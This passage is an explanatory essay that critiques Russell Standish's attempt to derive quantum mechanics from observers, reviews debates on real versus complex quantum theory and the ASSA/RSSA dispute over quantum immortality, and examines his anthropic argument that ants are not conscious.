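Unitarity again depends on the inner product. A classical random process is also linear and keeps the total probability at 1, but it preserves the sum of the probabilities, not the sum of squared amplitudes. Standish defines his inner product from the probabilities at one moment. When he uses it at later moments, after the probabilities have changed, he assumes the Born rule for the new state.

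The gap in the completeness argument is easier to repair. His proof covers only sequences of nested events, but a space with infinitely many results contains many others. Mathematicians routinely fill such gaps by adding the missing limits to the space.

### Why complex numbers?

Standish chooses complex coefficients on the grounds that they are the most general, but generality alone gives no reason to stop there, since the book itself names more general measures. According to *Locality implies Complex Numbers in Quantum Mechanics* (2025), Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann found in 1936 that their logical analysis of quantum theory also allowed real numbers and quaternions, which have three different square roots of -1 in place of i.

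In 2001 the physicist Lucien Hardy derived quantum theory from five axioms that do give a reason. He compares N, the number of states that a single measurement can reliably tell apart, with K, the number of probabilities needed to specify a state. His axioms are:

- Relative frequencies settle down to stable probabilities.
- K depends only on N and is as small as the other axioms allow.
- A system restricted to fewer distinguishable states behaves like a smaller system.
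- When two systems combine, their values of N multiply, and so do their values of K.
- A continuous, reversible change leads from any pure state (one that is not a mixture of others) to any other.

The last axiom excludes classical probability, in which K equals N, because a coin has no pure states between heads and tails. In quantum theory with complex numbers, K is N², so a two-state system has K = 4 and a pair of them has K = 16, which is 4 × 4. With real numbers, a two-state system has K = 3, but a pair has K = 10 instead of 9, so the fourth axiom excludes the real version.

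So the way systems combine rules out real numbers, and Standish's derivation, which concerns one observer and one ensemble, has no rule for combining systems. *Locality implies Complex Numbers in Quantum Mechanics* notes that for individual systems, quantum theory with real numbers is fully compatible with the standard theory.

The question became experimental in 2021, when Marc-Olivier Renou and colleagues described a test in which two independent sources send entangled particles to three laboratories. Entangled particles give results correlated more strongly than any classical theory of separate particles allows. If real quantum theory combines systems by the usual rule, the laboratories can score at most about 7.66 on a combination of their results, whereas complex quantum theory allows about 8.49. Ming-Cheng Chen and colleagues later measured 8.09. The sources don't have to be completely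 independent. *Partial independence suffices to rule out Real Quantum Theory experimentally* (2025) calculates how much quantum correlation between the sources a real theory would need.

These results exclude one kind of real-number theory. *Quantum mechanics based on real numbers* (2025) replaces the usual assumption about combined systems and reproduces every prediction of the complex theory. In *The Locality of Quantum Theory Does Not Require Complex Numbers* (2025), Timothée Hoffreumon constructs two real versions in which local operations still have local mathematical counterparts. One changes the rule for combining systems, and the other keeps that rule but drops the requirement that the matrices representing states and measurement results be positive. By contrast, *Locality implies Complex Numbers in Quantum Mechanics* argues that, for the models it considers, independent sources make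 the complex theory equivalent to a real one with hidden nonlocal parts.

The title of *Quantum theory based on real numbers cannot be experimentally falsified* (2026) directly contradicts the title of Renou's paper. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as using complex numbers. *The Requirement of (at least) Complex Structure for Quantum Mechanics* (2026) points out that the supposedly real versions still contain complex numbers, written as 2 × 2 tables of real numbers. For instance, one such table represents a quarter turn in the plane, and doing that turn twice reverses every arrow, just as multiplying by i twice is the same as multiplying by -1.

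Standish needs to explain why an observer's world has this structure, however the numbers are written, and his appeal to generality doesn't explain it.

### What the derivation leaves out

Even if every step worked, Standish would have only the framework of quantum mechanics. Schrödinger's equation can't be used to predict anything without a Hamiltonian, the operator for the system's energy. The Hamiltonian contains the masses and forces, so it is different for a hydrogen atom and a crystal. The derivation doesn't produce any of these, and it doesn't explain why space has three dimensions or why relativity holds.

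Standish draws partly on the physicist Victor Stenger, who tried to derive much of known physics from the requirement that its laws look the same from every point of view. For example, energy is conserved if the laws don't depend on when an experiment takes place, and momentum is conserved if they don't depend on where. Standish cites Stenger's work as an explanation of the correspondence principle. The work suits Standish's approach because the requirement concerns how observers describe the world. But physicists still have to discover by experiment which symmetries the particles and forces have.

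Standish also draws on Roy Frieden, who derives physical equations from Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity such as a particle's position. Frieden treats a measurement as a transfer of information from the system to the observer. He looks for the state that maximizes or minimizes the difference between the information obtained and the information present in the system. For a particle's position, the information obtained has the same mathematical form as the kinetic energy in Schrödinger's equation. But Frieden has to specify the information present in the system separately for each problem, and much of the physics particular to that problem comes from this specification.

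Marchal tries to derive quantum theory from the logic of what a machine can prove about itself. He adds conditions to "provable" until it resembles "observable with certainty", and gets rules similar to those of quantum logic, in which statements about incompatible measurements don't combine in the ordinary way. This could supply the incompatibility that Standish's projections lack, but getting from a logic of yes-or-no statements to amplitudes and probabilities would still take much more work.

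### Observers and physics in a loop

Standish explains physics by what observers need, while physics and biology explain observers by the evolution of brains. He accepts this circularity. It would be a fatal defect if he were describing a chain of causes, but it can also be treated as a requirement that the two explanations be consistent with each other. A classical world with classical brains would meet that requirement just as well, so the circularity can't replace the missing steps in the derivation.

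Standish writes on his website, HPCoders, that the requirement of compatibility with our existence links the laws of physics to the laws of psychology. He infers that cognitive science could falsify his theory. For example, if researchers found a conscious being that did not experience ordered moments, the TIME postulate would be false.

It is hard to see how they would establish this. People sometimes describe deep meditation as timeless, but only afterwards, when they remember the episode as coming between two others. Confirming TIME wouldn't help Standish much either, because a classical robot could have ordered moments too. Physicists could look for small nonlinear effects in atoms, which would more directly test the linearity he claims to derive. Finding one would refute both his conclusion and standard quantum mechanics.

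## How an observer should reason about being one among many

In Standish's derivation of quantum mechanics, each observer sees one outcome, as if it were chosen at random. His argument that we should expect a simple world also treats the observer as a random sample. Nick Bostrom proposed this self-sampling assumption in his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*. The sample comes from your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* points out that the assumption's stranger implications may depend on who belongs to that class.

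Suppose a building has either 10 numbered rooms or 1,000, with one person in each, and you wake up in room 7. A random occupant has a 1 in 10 chance of being in room 7 of the small building and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in room 7 of the large one. Your room number therefore favours the small building by a factor of 100.

In the doomsday argument, you reason from your place in the order of human births as you would from the room number, and conclude that humanity probably won't last very long. In *Theory of Nothing*, Standish estimates that it has just over a century left, assuming the worst case, in which the population keeps growing until it suddenly collapses.

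### Two rules for observer moments

Bostrom also proposed a version that samples observer moments instead of whole observers, so that a person's moments on Monday and Tuesday count separately. Members of the Everything list had already split over how to do this. Under the absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA), you reason as if your present moment were a random draw from all observer moments. Under the relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA), you take your present moment as given and treat only the next one as a random draw from the moments that could follow it.

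Jacques Mallah was the main defender of the ASSA. In August 1999 he wrote that he used these labels only because others insisted on them. He called the ASSA a tautology and the RSSA an error. Standish replied that each rule makes explicit which set one is sampling from, and they then argued about the meaning of "tautology". A year later Mallah told Bostrom that the list had two camps, "the ASSA (correct) and RSSA (idiotic)".

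Standish was not entirely consistent about how deep the disagreement went. In 1999 he called the two rules contradictory. In 2000 he described both as cases of Bostrom's rule with different reference classes, suited to different questions. He said arguments arise when people pose the questions badly. By 2005 he was again calling the rules incompatible.

It matters how the members of the class are weighted, as well as what the class includes. Standish thought in 1999 that the RSSA most likely uses the quantum measure, which weights each branch in proportion to its squared amplitude. The alternative is to count distinct conscious states equally, but their number grows exponentially with time. According to *The Quantum Doomsday Argument*, later moments would then outnumber earlier ones so heavily that anyone who finds herself at an early one should be almost certain of having no future experiences.

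### Whether many worlds implies immortality

The split came from a question James Higgo asked the list in November 1998 about whether the many-worlds interpretation implies immortality. If every outcome occurs, a person survives any illness or accident in some branch, and nobody experiences the branches in which they are dead. Some members concluded that a person always experiences surviving, an idea called quantum immortality. Everett believed it, according to a biography quoted in *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses* (2023).

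Mallah answered Higgo, "No, it sure doesn't." He explained that you survive in some worlds, but the total measure of all your copies falls by the same factor as your ordinary chance of survival. Hal Finney disagreed, at least for identical copies.

Mallah later explained his distinction between measure and effective probability in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009). Measure is the amount of consciousness that has a given experience, and the "effective probability" of an experience is its measure divided by the total measure. Suppose a patient starts with 100 units of measure and has a disease that one person in ten survives. Afterwards 10 units remain, all belonging to survivors, so the effective probability of being a survivor is 10/10, or 1. It is 1 only because the total has fallen from 100 to 10. The deaths don't add consciousness to the surviving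 branches, because events in one branch don't physically influence another.

Mallah's best-known objection is that we are too young. In April 1999 he wrote that if many worlds did make the average observer immortal, this would disprove many worlds, because "we don't seem to be drawn from an immortal distribution of effective probability". In his paper he argues more formally that an infinite afterlife would contain infinitely more observer moments than a normal lifespan, so the effective probability of finding oneself within a normal lifespan would be zero. Since we do find ourselves within one, he concludes that there is no infinite afterlife.

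A toy case shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose the chance of surviving each century is one half.

| Share of all observer moments | 1st century | 2nd | 3rd | All later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by survival, with no upper limit | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Equal weights over ten centuries | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 7/10 |

Somebody in their first century is in a typical position if the first row is right, but not if the second is. Being in your first century therefore favours the first row by a factor of five, and with equal weights over a million centuries the factor would be 500,000. Mallah accepts that many worlds contains a few extremely old people, but thinks they have too little measure for anyone to expect to become one. He also thinks that believers in quantum immortality need something like the second row, since they assume that a person's total measure never falls.

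Standish calls this a "doomsday style argument" and rejects the sampling behind it. Under the RSSA, as he stated it in 2005, only the moment of birth is sampled from an absolute measure, and every later moment is conditional on the one before. An immortal would have to pass through 40 to reach a million, so being 40 is not surprising. He had already objected in 2000 that the ASSA treats all moments of a life as equivalent, and that this must be wrong when the question is about age.

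This avoids Mallah's conclusion, but then your age can't be evidence of how long people live. If a patient with amnesia forgot whether people live for 80 years or 8 million, and then learned that she was 40, she would surely be right to favour 80 years. The obvious way to justify this is to treat her present moment as a sample from a life. Standish allows that the ASSA is appropriate for some questions, but he doesn't explain why this isn't one of them.

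Standish (2009) also tried to turn the argument against Mallah, telling the list that it "predicts that we should be neonatal infants". He had said earlier that the absolute measure of a moment depends on how much history it contains. An adult's memories take far more bits to describe than a newborn's, so any particular adult moment has much less measure, and being an adult would be odd on the ASSA.

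Mallah replied that this confuses the measure of one state with the total measure of everyone at that age. If a child develops into N different adults, each has 1/N of the child's measure, but together they have all of it. Only deaths reduce the total. If 10% of people die between the ages of 4 and 30, being 30 is only slightly less likely than being 4, and since adulthood lasts longer than childhood, a random moment probably belongs to an adult.

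Mallah is right about this, and the same result holds in Standish's own ensemble. Reading another 20 bits divides the measure of a description by about a million, but those bits also have about a million possible values. The total measure falls only if some of the continuations contain no observer.

### The missing premise

The RSSA alone doesn't imply immortality. In the toy case, someone who uses it could say that half the measure of the next century contains a successor to her present self, and give herself a 50% chance of reaching it. To raise that to 100%, she has to ignore the half without a successor, which requires assuming that every observer moment has a successor and that the observer is certain to experience one.

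Nobody has proved this premise. Standish's TIME postulate puts an observer's moments in order, but an ordered sequence can have a last member. In an ensemble of all descriptions, some string will continue any given life, but it doesn't follow that the person who lived that life will experience the continuation. In the 2009 thread, Jesse Mazer identified the crux as whether a mind always goes on to a next moment if a suitable brain state exists anywhere, or whether there is some chance that its experience ends.

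It is also unclear what counts as a successor. Standish says quantum immortality predicts only that we should all have a "good innings". What follows might be senility, an afterlife, uploading to a computer or rebirth as a different consciousness. If rebirth as a different consciousness counts, "survival" lacks most of what people want from it.

Stathis Papaioannou tested the premise with a thought experiment about a simulated person. Two computers run the same minute of her life, from 5:00 to 5:01, and then stop. A third computer loads the saved data and runs the next minute. Papaioannou thought that at 5:00 she should be certain of experiencing the second minute. Mallah replied that this depends on how one defines a person. One definition could allow both streams to continue on the third computer, while another could allow only one to continue if the data came from only one of the first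 two computers. By his measure, the second minute contains half as much consciousness as the first under either definition.

Papaioannou, Quentin Anciaux and Marchal all argued for the relative view in 2009, and Marchal joked that the RSSA had won on the list. But in a 2019 thread, a member wrote that nobody had satisfactorily rebutted Mallah. Bostrom had stayed out of the dispute in his thesis, but the views he expressed to the list in 2000 were closer to Mallah's on immortality.

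Mazer had tried in 2004 to keep both rules. In his scheme, your chance of becoming a given moment depends partly on how similar it is to your present one and partly on its absolute measure. That measure depends on how many other high-measure moments lead to it, much as Google ranks a page by the ranks of the pages that link to it. He hoped that the equations would have a single solution and so settle the reference class too. They might not, because if two groups of moments had no links between them, the equations alone wouldn't fix how much measure each group should get.

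Philosophers and physicists are also divided. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* lists Tegmark among those who expect to experience survival, and Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace among those who do not. But Tegmark does not believe in immortality in general. In a letter that Mallah quotes, he accepts that if the argument were flawless, he would expect to be "the oldest guy on the planet", but he suggests that awareness instead fades gradually with age. Mallah agreed with the conclusion but not the reason, since a mind fading in one branch does not affect alert minds in other branches. *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses* reports that most modern discussions reject quantum immortality, even those by supporters of many worlds.

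The argument gives nobody a reason to risk a life. Its premise is contested, and even if it were true, the person who survived might not be healthy or happy. When someone dies in one branch, their family and friends there lose them, whatever happens in another branch. Bostrom advised people to translate the wish for a good outcome into a wish that branches with that outcome have a high amplitude, and then to "continue as if nothing had happened".

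### Ants, nations and body mass

Since Standish treats birth as a random sample, he also asks why we were born human. In *Ants are not Conscious* (2008), which the *Open Journal of Philosophy* published in 2013, he starts from the fact that ants vastly outnumber people and make up an estimated 15 to 20% of the mass of all land animals. If ants were conscious, a random conscious animal would almost certainly be an ant or something like it. Since we are human, he infers that ants aren't conscious.

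One objection is that the same reasoning would make the Chinese unconscious, since Standish was born in Australia and China has about 50 times as many people. He answers that the question is badly posed. About 20% of people are Chinese and 80% are not, so not being Chinese is unremarkable. A better question is how large a country one should expect to be born in. If the number of countries with population x is proportional to 1/x, he says, the rarity of large countries exactly cancels their size, and one should expect every size equally.

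This is a mistake if "any size" means any order of magnitude. Under a 1/x law, countries of 100 million to a billion people would have ten times as many inhabitants in total as countries of 10 to 100 million, because the range is ten times as wide. His actual figures still support his claim. The larger group has about 1.5 billion people and the smaller about 2.1 billion, while India and China together have about 2.4 billion. Standish found that a lognormal curve fits the data far better than 1/x.

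Ants are also a whole family of species, whereas humans are one, so he replaces the question about species with one about body mass. Damuth's law is the observation that a species' population density falls as its body mass to the power 3/4. Let S(m) be the number of species of mass m and P(m) the number of individual animals of that mass. Then P is proportional to S × m^(-3/4). A field study of grassland insects found that S is roughly proportional to the square root of P. Putting this into the first relation gives

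P(m) ∝ m^(-3/2).

The share of animals heavier than m is then inversely proportional to the square root of m, so only a tenth of animals are at least a hundred times heavier than the smallest. If every animal from the smallest ant upwards were conscious, about 1 in 10,000 of them would weigh more than 10 kg. Including tiny nematode worms would make it 1 in 100,000. From these figures, Standish derives 99% confidence that not all animals down to the size of ants are conscious, and 99.7% for nematodes. For mammals, starting with a 2-gram shrew, he gets about 90%, which he considers too weak to rule anything out.

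The formula has little biological evidence behind it. Standish admits that the field study covered only insects and missed the huge diversity of nematodes, yet he applies its result to animals whose masses differ by a factor of ten billion. But even a very inaccurate exponent would leave small animals in the majority, so the argument depends mainly on how observers are sampled.

By Standish's formula, about 1 mammal in 70 weighs more than 10 kg. If all mammals are conscious, the same fraction of conscious mammals exceeds that weight, whereas if only mammals above 10 kg are conscious, all conscious mammals do. Someone who gave these hypotheses even odds and then considered their own weight should therefore favour the second by 70 to 1 and conclude that cats are not conscious. Standish avoids this conclusion only because his method of converting the numbers gives a lower confidence and he applies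 the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The problem is the reference class. Everyone who wonders why they aren't an ant is human, whether ants feel nothing or are conscious and outnumber us a million to one. So if the class includes only creatures that can follow the argument, being human is certain in both cases and is no evidence about whether ants are conscious.

Standish mentions this narrower class but chooses the widest one, all conscious animals on Earth. He concedes that one could read the paper as being about which animals belong in the reference class, not about consciousness. On that reading, ants could fall outside the class and still feel pain. Jason, a list member, objected in 2008 that human observer moments exist whether or not ant ones do. Standish replied that one can't define the reference class arbitrarily, but his own choice needs a defence too. *Antropocentric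 Bias* argues that this kind of inference isn't specific to observers, since it works for any set one might have selected from.

### Mirrors and insects

If consciousness requires self-awareness, as Standish infers, we can investigate animals more directly. In the mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal's body where the animal can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether it touches or inspects the spot. Standish agrees that the test favours animals that rely on sight. A dog might fail it and still recognise its own scent. He requires only the capacity for self-awareness, so people who temporarily lose their sense of self aren't counterexamples.

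More species have passed the mirror test since Standish published his book in 2006. Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss reported later that year that an Asian elephant had touched a mark on her head. Helmut Prior and colleagues found in 2008 that some magpies tried to remove coloured stickers from their throats. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that cleaner wrasse, reef fish that weigh a few grams, scraped their throats after seeing a mark there in a mirror. Researchers still disagree about whether this shows self-awareness or something simpler.

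Ants may have passed the mirror test too. In 2015 Marie-Claire and Roger Cammaerts reported that ants with a blue dot on the face tried to clean it off when they could see themselves in a mirror. The finding would be awkward for Standish, but it is surprising, comes from one laboratory and needs independent replication.

The evidence is better for bees, which are close relatives of ants. In experiments published in 2022, bumblebees put up with uncomfortable heat to reach a sweeter sugar solution but avoided the heat when the reward was no better, so they were weighing heat against sweetness and not just reacting by reflex. Other bumblebees repeatedly rolled small balls around for no reward, which looks like play. In 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which recognises "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience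 in insects.

None of this proves that ants are conscious, and the biologist Daniel Friedman and a colleague noted in 2019 that there is no consensus on which physical systems are. But these experiments at least examine what insects do. Taken at face value, Standish's factor of 10,000 would outweigh almost any evidence that an experiment on ants could provide, which is a good reason to distrust the sampling rule that produced it.
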